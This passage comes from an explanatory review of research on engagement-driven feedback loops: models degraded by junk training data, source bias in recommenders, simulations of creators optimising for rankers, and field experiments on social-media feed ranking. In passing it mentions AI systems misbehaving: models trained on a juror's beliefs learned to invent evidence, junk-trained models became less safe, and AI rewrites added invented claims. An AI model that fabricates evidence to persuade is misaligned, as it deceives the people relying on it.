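| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Every model did worse on both tests after junk training than after control training, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four, scored less than one point below its control on long texts. The headline figures come from Llama 3 8B, the model most sensitive to junk.

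The paper also reports that training on junk made models less safe and gave them "dark" personality traits, but these results are even less consistent. On a test of psychopathy, Llama's score rose from 2 to 76 after junk training, but it also rose to 40 after control training, and Qwen2.5 7B scored about 1 or less in every case.

### How much of the damage comes from popularity

The junk and control sets differ in both length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues also selected posts by each separately. For Llama, the gap between junk and control in science was 16.6 points when they selected by popularity alone and 10.0 points by length alone. On long texts, the gap was 13.7 points for popularity and 16.9 for length. The paper's counts imply that posts with more than 500 reactions were about 10% longer on average than posts with none, so selecting for popularity did not simply select for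 short posts.

However, comparing against posts that nobody liked exaggerates the effect of engagement selection, because a developer would otherwise usually train on an unselected sample. Xing and colleagues also compared against an unselected sample and against C4, a collection of ordinary web text. All rows below are for Llama 3 8B.

| Further training data | Science | Long text |
|---|---|---|
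| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Long posts without engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on random posts caused about half of the total drop in science scores and about three quarters of the drop in long-text scores. Choosing short, popular posts instead of random ones lowered science scores by roughly another 10 points and long-text scores by roughly another 5. The 5-point figure is uncertain because the paper gives two long-text scores, 80.0 and 85.2, for what appears to be the same model, trained on half junk and half control data.

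The junk-trained Llama skipped reasoning in about three quarters of the science questions it got wrong, even though it was prompted to reason before answering. After training on posts selected only for being short, it skipped reasoning in 30% of its errors. These errors suggest that the junk training may have weakened the model's tendency to work through problems more than it removed the knowledge needed to solve them.

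The conditions were also more extreme than in ordinary training. When junk made up 20% of the data and control posts the rest, Llama scored 71.2 in science, compared with 72.1 with no junk, and did equally well on long texts. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less, most of the damage disappeared, though the model also learned less from the posts. A model with 70 billion parameters lost 5 points on science questions answered without step-by-step reasoning. Xing and colleagues reported no control for that model, so some of its loss may come from further training of any kind.

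Xing and colleagues also tried defining junk as posts with features such as clickbait or exaggerated claims. They had GPT-4o-mini separate these from high-quality posts, and its labels agreed with human judgments 76% of the time. This kind of junk did less harm to Llama than short, popular posts had, and mixing in 20% high-quality posts removed nearly all of the loss in both tests. A filter based on this kind of quality label could therefore miss some of the more harmful posts.

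### How far retraining repaired the models

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the junk-trained Llama with up to 50,000 instruction examples, ten times the usual number and almost five times as many tokens as the junk. In the best repaired models, the gap with the original narrowed from 23 points to 9 on long texts, but only from 20 to 17.3 in science reasoning. Further training on ordinary web text or on the control posts helped less than the instruction examples.

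Feedback at the time of answering worked better at reducing skipped reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini pointed out flaws in Llama's reasoning and Llama tried again, the rate returned to about its original level after six attempts. But this outside feedback does not undo the damage, and GPT-4o-mini may have supplied some of the missing knowledge and logic. The damaged model's own criticism made its results worse.

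These repair attempts were small, and a commercial developer could use far more data or go back to an earlier version of the model. The experiment therefore shows that the damage persists after a modest correction, but not that it is permanent.

### Other evidence on junk data

No other team appears to have published an attempt to replicate the brain-rot experiment. The closest related work, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), provides contrary evidence. It compares models trained from scratch on unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained for long enough on the unfiltered text predicted good-quality text best.

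Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the training data: random strings of letters, and web pages with their words shuffled. Large models eventually did about as well with the random strings as without them, and most mixtures with shuffled pages improved their predictions. A shuffled page still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

The two studies are compatible. Mohri and colleagues mixed junk with normal text from the start, so a large model could learn to tell the two apart, while Xing and colleagues trained a finished model on junk alone. Mohri and colleagues also measured mainly how well models predict text, while Xing and colleagues tested reasoning. Random letters are also easier to recognize as junk than a fluent, engaging post. Mohri and colleagues accept that false content that looks just like good text could do harm, but they found little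 of it in their archive, which ends before 2023. The invented evidence and figures in the persuasion experiments are this kind of content.

How much developers train on engagement-selected text is a separate question. Xing and colleagues calculate that about 17% of the Pile, a public training set, resembles social media or other user-generated content. But a crawler that saves one copy of each post gives a popular post no more weight than an ignored one. Engagement then affects the training data only indirectly, through what people choose to write, copy and keep online, and removing duplicates cancels part of that effect. In *Rot, Rinse, Repeat*, a December 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Alexandra Frye called the spread of this style an "optimization funnel" rather than a true feedback loop, arguing that platforms promote the style but training does not yet reinforce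 it. People's choices already shape some image datasets, such as JourneyDB, though choosing a picture to enlarge is different from making it go viral.

### Selecting for accuracy

Selection can be harmful or helpful, depending on what the selectors reward. The formula that favours sensational items applies equally to accurate ones. If careful readers do the selecting and give accurate items a reward 0.2 higher, the sensational share falls from 10% to 1.5% in ten rounds.

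*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines selection by an outside verifier, which can be a person or a better model. In one experiment, a model repeatedly retrained on its own images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds without verification, the digits had degraded badly and lost variety. When a verifier filtered the images each round, the digits became clearer and more realistic. For a simple regression model, the paper proves that verification can improve the estimate in the short term.

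*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data gave much better results than training on unverified data and, in some settings, better results than training on the full set of human writing.

A developer can also favour independent material without checking each item. Amin and colleagues showed that when the synthetic share of new data is high enough, giving extra weight to the first, purely human batch estimates an average more accurately than weighting all data equally. The developer only needs to know which data predates the contamination.

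The verifier's knowledge limits the benefits of verification. In the regression model, repeated retraining eventually pulls the estimate to the verifier's "knowledge center", whether or not that center is correct. A verifier that relied on well-known sources could steadily remove errors about famous people but also remove correct claims about obscure people because it could not confirm them.

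## Simulations that close the loop

The experiments on training data tested one or two links of the loop at a time. Simulations can run several links together for many rounds, using the researchers' assumptions about how users, items and rankers behave.

Retraining a recommender can concentrate demand even without AI content. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. Individual customers came to buy a wider range of products, but total demand became concentrated on fewer products. So if demand concentrates in a simulation that includes AI content, the AI content may not be the cause.

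### How source bias grows

Source bias is a ranker's tendency to place AI-written items above human-written items of equal relevance. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured it on Amazon health, beauty and sports products. They had language models rewrite each product description, so every product had a human version and an AI version with the same meaning. Four recommenders then predicted each shopper's next product from the previous ones.

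Zhou and colleagues scored the recommenders on how close to the top they placed the right product, counting only the human version as right and then only the AI version. With the sign reversed from the paper's, so that a positive number favours AI, their measure of bias is

gap = (AI score − human score) ÷ average of the two scores

For example, one recommender scored 34.9 for human descriptions of sports products and 52.7 for AI descriptions, a gap of 41%.

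The study has three phases, meant to represent the past, present and future:

1. **Human content dominates.** The recommenders train only on human descriptions and then rank a mixture. With ChatGPT's rewrites, the AI versions came out ahead in 21 of 24 combinations of recommender, text encoder and product category.
2. **Human and AI content coexist.** Shoppers' histories now include AI versions too. The larger the AI share of the histories, the more every recommender favoured AI versions, even without retraining.
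3. **AI content dominates.** The recommender ranks the mixture, simulated shoppers click, and the recommender retrains on those clicks and on histories with the same AI share as the clicks. The gap grew with each round until it levelled off.

Zhou and colleagues cite research that traces source bias to the language models that rankers use to process text, because AI writing is more predictable to those models. But when the researchers' colleagues compared 150 pairs of descriptions, they were about as willing to buy from one version as from the other.

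The table shows the gaps for health products. A gap of 120% means the AI versions scored four times as high as the human ones.

| Recommender | Before the loop | In the loop | In the loop, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 17% | 122% | 5% |
| SASRec | 37% | 122% | −5% |
| BERT4Rec | 15% | 109% | −13% |
| LRURec | −5% | 120% | 8% |

The main loop simulated an extreme case in which shoppers looked only at the top item. In the click model, the chance that a shopper looks at position k is k^(−η), so if η is 1, the second position gets half as many looks as the first. Zhou and colleagues set η to infinity, so an item ranked first by even a tiny margin got every click. The bias also grew with three other click models, which learn their behaviour from data, so the direction of the result is fairly robust, though its size may not be.

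The supply of content never changed. Each product had one human and one AI version, so AI's share of supply was always 50% and the amplification ratio could not exceed 2. Shoppers lost little because both versions described the same product. The ranking would hurt sellers who write their own descriptions, but real sellers could respond by having AI rewrite them, and if they all did, there would be no human versions left for the ranker to disadvantage.

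### Corrections that survive retraining

The correction in the table's last column works without detecting AI text. A language model rewrites every description, whoever or whatever wrote it, and training penalizes the recommender for scoring the two versions differently. In simplified form,

loss = ranking loss + α·|score of original − score of rewrite| + β·(the same difference for shoppers' histories)

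where α and β set the strength of the penalties. Accuracy rose slightly in 8 of 12 tests and fell slightly in the other 4. The correction was less complete when ChatGPT alone wrote the AI descriptions and a different model, Llama 3, wrote the rewrites for the penalty. In that case, gaps of up to 29% remained.

Earlier bias corrections went too far when used in the loop, and the recommenders favoured human text until it dominated. The loop can therefore amplify an advantage for either human or AI text. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, researchers test most bias corrections on a single round of data, and some that work at first fail after many rounds of retraining.

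### Whether AI text makes recommendations worse

Zhou and colleagues also found that the recommenders' accuracy fell between the first and twentieth rounds in all 12 tests, by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute this to the AI text, but they did not report results for a loop with only human text, so some of the loss may instead come from repeatedly training on simulated clicks.

*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) isolated the effect of the text, although in a single round of training rather than a loop. The study used 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews written before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4o-mini polished each review and also wrote a separate version using only the reviewer's ratings and facts about the hotel. The recommender predicted how many stars a user would give a hotel from earlier reviews by that user and earlier reviews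 of that hotel.

| Reviews used for training and testing | Typical error, in stars |
|---|---|
| None | 1.154 |
| Human | 1.014 |
| Polished by AI | 1.029 |
| Generated by AI | 1.052 |

Replacing human reviews with AI-generated ones raised the error by 1.5% to 4%, much less than removing reviews did. The damage came from training on generated reviews. A recommender trained on human reviews was just as accurate when given generated ones, with an error of 1.011, while one trained on generated reviews was less accurate on both kinds.

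Some of the loss also came from the prompt. When Ziv and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for an encouraging tone, the error fell from 1.052 to 1.030, more than halfway to the human result. The study based every AI review on a real customer's ratings, so fake reviews by people who never stayed at the hotel could do more harm.

### How much real behaviour remains

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studied recommenders that use language models to write user profiles, add missing data or choose items. It varied the amount of real behaviour in the loop, while the items, which were films, books and local businesses, stayed the same.

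Park and colleagues trained each recommender on the earlier part of a log of real activity and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, the recommender chose as many items for each user as that user had actually consumed. The simulation recorded all of these items as consumed and retrained the recommender.

On the film data, a recommender called A-LLMRec lost up to 6.2% of its recall, the share of users' real choices that it found. But when half of the recorded items were users' real choices, recall rose by 23.7% over the same five periods. Whether recall fell or rose therefore depended on how often people were assumed to ignore recommendations. Zhou and colleagues' loop, in which all clicks are simulated, is closer to the case where recall fell.

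Other errors persisted. One language model guessed film viewers' occupations for their profiles, and more than 93% of its guesses stayed wrong throughout. In the tests before the loop began, between 4% and 13% of the items that A-LLMRec recommended did not exist.

Park and colleagues also report growing separation between two groups of A-LLMRec's film viewers, whose distance in the model's internal representation rose from 3.73 to 9.29. They grouped users by their final positions and then traced the groups back, which makes growth more likely to appear. A conventional recommender showed little or no such separation under the same procedure, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the result. But because the two groups had watched almost the same mix of genres and received similarly popular recommendations, the growing distance doesn't show that people's tastes became narrower or more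 opposed.

### Twenty rounds of writing for a ranker

In these loops, the ranker learned while the items stayed fixed. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did the reverse: the ranker stayed fixed while creators kept rewriting their documents to please it. Their simulation covers six domains, with 20 queries in each and 5 to 10 documents per query. Each round has up to four steps:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, ranks the documents for each query five times, in a different starting order each time. The simulation averages the ranks.
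2. **Find what winners share.** The simulation measures 25 features of each document, such as length, number of citations and similarity to the query. A statistical model picks the five that best separate the top 10% of documents from the rest. The winners' averages on these features become the target.
3. **Rewrite.** Each losing document has a 29% chance, on average, of a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini moves its features towards the target, with instructions to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
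4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The main measure is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the target and its judged quality. If it is high, creators who imitate the winners also move towards the features of good documents. The table shows how this correlation changes over 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

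| Domain | Correlation between fit and quality | Judged quality | Similarity between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

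After twenty rounds of optimizing documents for the ranker, the correlation between fit and judged quality had fallen in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, so a good fit was a weaker sign of quality. But the documents hardly got worse. Judged quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debate, and fell most in books, by 0.18 points. Variety changed little in any domain.

The correlation between fit and quality was weak from the start, averaging only 0.12. About four fifths of the average fall came in the first five rounds, after which the correlation stayed between 0.05 and 0.07. In news, however, the correlation was higher after 15 rounds than at the start, so a study that stopped there would have found five falls and one rise.

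The starting values are noisy too. When Gao and colleagues reran the debate simulation with a slightly different rule for choosing which documents to rewrite, the correlation started at 0.050 instead of 0.104, even though the rule could not yet have had any effect. That difference is almost as large as the average fall. The correlation still fell in the second set of runs, which supports the direction of the result.

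### Chasing the ranking or just rewriting

Repeated rewriting could weaken the correlation regardless of the target. For example, a language model might give good and bad documents the same polish, so their quality would be harder to judge from their measurable features. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets and the same rewriting process.

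| Domain | Change with targets from winners | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This control lets the experiment separate the effect of the ranker's incentives from the effect of rewriting. Most of the fall appears to come from imitating the winners, although about a third of the fall in news also occurred with random targets. The control had only three runs per domain, and in debate its correlation started at 0.009, which left little room to fall. Retail gives the fairest comparison because both versions started near 0.1.

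A separate check found invented claims in 3.4% of rewrites, with no sign of an increase over time. But it compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so this rate doesn't measure how inventions accumulate in a document. A document that never wins is rewritten 5.7 times on average in 20 rounds. If each rewrite has an independent 3.4% risk, the document has about an 18% chance of gaining at least one invented claim. The quality judge was given only the current text, so it could easily miss a plausible invention.

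The judge is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for readers. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with those of human annotators on a sample of 60 documents. The ranking is also a reasonable proxy for visibility within the simulation. When the ranker wrote answers from the documents, a document it cited outranked one it did not cite about 85% of the time.

### Creators who take advice from AI

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, built a simulation in which users change too. Fifty numbers represent each user's tastes. Watching most of a video or liking it moves the user's tastes towards that video, and skipping it quickly moves them away. The platform ranks videos by fixed rules that take engagement into account. It shows a new video to about 100 people, then to about 500 if it does well, and promotes it widely if it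 keeps doing well.

In one experiment, GPT-4 gave creators three-day plans based on current trends and each creator's recent results. Creators without this planner followed a fixed template. The experiment varied the share of creators who used the planner and the ways they could earn money, across 48 runs of 350 steps each. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every creator gets the same amount to 1 if one creator gets everything.

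| Outcome | Template | GPT-4 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time, in seconds | 9.68 | 9.67 |
| Revenue from viewers' gifts | 5,491 | 5,690 |
| Gini coefficient of views | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| Gini coefficient of gifts | 0.624 | 0.584 |

The 3.6% increase in gift revenue is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The small fall in the inequality of views is more reliable. The planner's effects may be larger than these averages, because a quarter of the runs in the planner group had an adoption rate of zero.

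In a second experiment, the platform used GPT-4 to predict which hashtags would take off and boosted them early. Watch time rose by 1.3%, but views became more concentrated, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.886 to 0.964. AI advice for creators, by contrast, had spread views slightly more evenly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the platform's control preserved diversity because the variety of hashtags did not change. However, that measure was identical to three decimal places with and without control, so it probably describes the videos that creators published rather than the ones people watched.

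The simulation represents videos only as lists of features such as category, length and hashtags, so it can't show whether content becomes less accurate, whether it misleads users, or whether they regret watching it.

### Which parts can adapt

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) also lets users and the ranker adapt to each other. Language models with memories play the users, and the recommender retrains on their choices after each cycle. But the simulation has no creators who respond with new items.

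| Simulation | Ranker | Content | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Retrains | Fixed pairs of descriptions | Fixed click rule, changing histories |
| Park and colleagues | Retrains | Fixed items | Accept all or half of the recommendations |
| *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* | Retrains | No generator | Preferences change with experience |
| Gao and colleagues | Fixed | AI rewrites towards the winners | None |
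| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed rules, changing engagement data | AI plans respond to results | Tastes change with viewing |

None of these studies lets the generator, ranker and users all learn. The short-video simulation comes closest because all three respond to what happened before, but it doesn't retrain its ranker or GPT-4.

Holding parts of these simulations fixed could make their results too pessimistic or too optimistic. A platform that noticed what creators in *CHASE* were imitating could change its ranker, much as X changes its weights. But a generator trained on its own successes could learn tricks outside the 25 features, as the prosecutors trained on a juror's beliefs learned to invent evidence. Users who can leave would limit how bad the content gets, as in the clickbait game, but the shoppers in Zhou and colleagues' loop cannot leave.

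These simulations are also too short to establish an equilibrium. Source bias levelled off in Zhou and colleagues' loop, but only with sellers who never changed their descriptions. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusions to 20 rounds.

A small simulation in which all three parts learn should be affordable. El and Zou's training runs were cheap, and the language-model calls in *EchoTrace* cost at most $122 per period for any one recommender and dataset. The simulation would need a measure of content quality separate from engagement. Of the closed-loop simulations in the table, only *CHASE* scores the content itself, and it uses a language model as the judge.

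## Field experiments and audits of engagement ranking

The simulations relied on assumptions about how people respond to a ranker. Researchers have tested rankers on real users by changing some users' feeds and comparing those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Others have used automated accounts to record what a ranker shows them. Most of this work concerns politics, and it does not separate AI-generated posts from human ones, so it is evidence about ranking in general rather than about the ranking of AI-generated posts.

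### Replacing the ranked feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election on Facebook and Instagram users who had consented to take part. Randomly chosen participants got a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with the ranked feed. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The table applies the university's reported changes to the average Facebook feed.

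| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Facebook's ranker therefore showed people fewer untrustworthy sources but more incivility. Guess and colleagues nevertheless found no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarization or affective polarization (dislike of the other party).

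Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the ranker in this comparison was not the usual one. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

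Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, a rough calculation suggests the usual ranker would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. But the fall began in November, almost halfway through the experiment, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 40.9%. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently.

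The episode is also evidence that a platform can reduce misinformation by changing its ranker. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later dropped the safeguards in order to protect its growth.

Other experiments from the same project each changed one part of the feed. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. But it also cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. Reshared posts had included much of the reliable reporting that people saw.

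*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a more targeted change that cut the content people saw from such sources in their feeds by about 70%. The change had no measurable effect on many outcomes the researchers specified in advance. The average user had already seen little of this content, since a small group accounted for most of the exposure. An average effect near zero could therefore hide an effect on that group.

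### Switching the ranker on

The Meta experiment removed ranking from the feeds of people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. X lets users choose between the two, so the researchers did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

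Among those users, switching to the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% without the switch. Switching the ranker off changed the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

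Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because the ranker changes whom people follow. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow in a chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than among users who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

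If this explanation is right, the Meta experiment could not have detected the full effect of ranking, because earlier ranking had already partly shaped its participants' chronological feeds. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not rule out differences in personality.

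A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest difference is that the ranked feed had less than half as many posts by news organizations as the chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed also averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranker itself created part of that gap, because it had already shown those posts to more people.

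### What users say they want

A ranker that favours entertainment over news may be showing people what they prefer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

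The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. A positive number means the ranked tweets had more of the quality measured.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
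| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Engagement was a passable proxy for what Twitter users wanted, except in politics. Twitter's ranker did slightly better than a chronological feed at choosing tweets that people wanted overall, but it did worse with political tweets, and the ones it chose were much angrier. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

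Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side. Asking users what they want could therefore reduce anger but narrow the range of views they see, unless the platform also sets a goal of its own.

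The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by the engagement ranker, so a platform with millions of candidates might do better. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied only participants' exposure to hostile political posts, whereas switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed on X, and a language model scored every political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people saw.

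The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, each of whom took part for ten days. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more to others'. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
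| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The researchers compared the changes in warmth with long-term US trends and found them equal to about three years of rising or falling hostility between the parties. The changes are small on the scale, though, and both 95% confidence intervals come close to zero. The effects on anger had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

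Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. The 2024 version of the study reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see. Showing fewer hostile posts therefore appears to reduce engagement modestly, which gives a company that is paid for attention some reason not to do it.

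Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. This may not conflict with the finding that Twitter's engagement ranker favoured hostility, because all the posts compared had already passed through X's ranker, which would tend to select hostile and moderate posts with similar expected engagement. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the posts that the ranker left out.

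### How much people choose for themselves

People also seek out partisan material without a ranker's help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate users' choices from YouTube's. Their automated accounts first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then kept watching what the user watched, while the others each followed a fixed rule, choosing the top sidebar suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion or a random homepage suggestion.

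Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that the YouTube accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the real users had chosen. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. They conclude that viewing mostly reflects personal preference, at least since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

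This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads typical viewers to ever more partisan videos, but weaker evidence about where their preferences come from. That is because the users' histories included earlier recommendations, and an automated account can't develop a taste for what it watches. On X, the ranker influenced whom people followed, and those follows would have looked like personal preference to anyone who studied their feeds afterwards.

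For the median Facebook user in 2020, 50.4% of content came from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the like-minded share for some users. Those users also saw less uncivil content and less content from repeat sources of misinformation, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

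### Where the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes.

| Study | What ranking did to exposure | Attitudes | Engagement or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Fewer untrustworthy sources, more incivility | No detectable change | More time spent |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Less news, more activism and entertainment | More conservative after switching on, no change after switching off | More engagement after switching on |
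| Milli and colleagues | More anger and partisanship | Worse feelings about the other side just after reading | Slightly more wanted overall, less wanted for politics |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Researchers set the amount of hostility | Colder with more hostility, warmer with less | Slightly less use with less hostility |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | More moderate than users' own choices | Not measured | Not measured |

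The studies all found that ranking substantially changes what people see. Their findings on attitudes differ, partly because Milli and colleagues asked about feelings right after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues looked for changes that lasted weeks or months. The questions also differed. On X, the ranker affected opinions about current events but not affective polarization, and the Meta experiment had concentrated on attitudes that change slowly.

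Experiments on X have produced conflicting results on affective polarization, which changed when researchers moved hostile posts but not when they switched the whole ranker on or off. There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct support. The ranked feed also adds entertainment, which could offset the effect of its political posts. And the experiment that moved hostile posts took place during an election campaign, when people may have reacted more strongly to hostility.

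The clearest evidence for link 1, that rankers favour some content regardless of its worth to users, is that the ranked feed had more of the political tweets that people wanted less. This establishes the link for politics on one platform in early 2023, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking favours worse content in general, since Facebook's ranker reduced untrustworthy content and YouTube's ranker recommended milder videos than people chose. Satisfaction is also only one part of worth, and none of these experiments checked whether the individual posts that ranking promoted were accurate.

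### Automated accounts on TikTok

Experiments with real users are expensive, so many researchers audit platforms with automated accounts, often called sock puppets. The accounts watch, like or skip videos according to fixed rules, and the researchers record what the platform recommends. Stray and colleagues warn that this method can overestimate how much extreme content a platform recommends to real people, who are less single-minded.

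In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make 68 accounts behave more like people. The model used each video's description and transcript to determine whether the video suited the account's interests. In one test, groups of eight accounts started with videos on a single divisive topic. Over the next 15 days, they watched more videos that matched their views, as well as any cooking videos TikTok offered.

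| Starting topic | Videos on that topic that TikTok recommended |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos eventually took over the feeds for every topic except politics, where political videos stayed at roughly 60% to 80% of recommendations for most of the period. Popularity alone can't explain the difference, because vaccine and political hashtags were about equally common. TikTok may deliberately limit topics that attract misinformation. If so, it also limits accurate videos on those topics, since accounts that supported vaccination or climate action saw few of them too.

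Four more accounts watched political videos from both sides. Videos critical of the American right made up about 85% of the stance-taking videos TikTok showed them at first and 90% by the end. Earlier audits had found a tilt towards the right around the 2024 election. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may explain the difference. They report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²², but a test that counted each account once could not produce a value nearly that small, so the result is much less certain than it looks.

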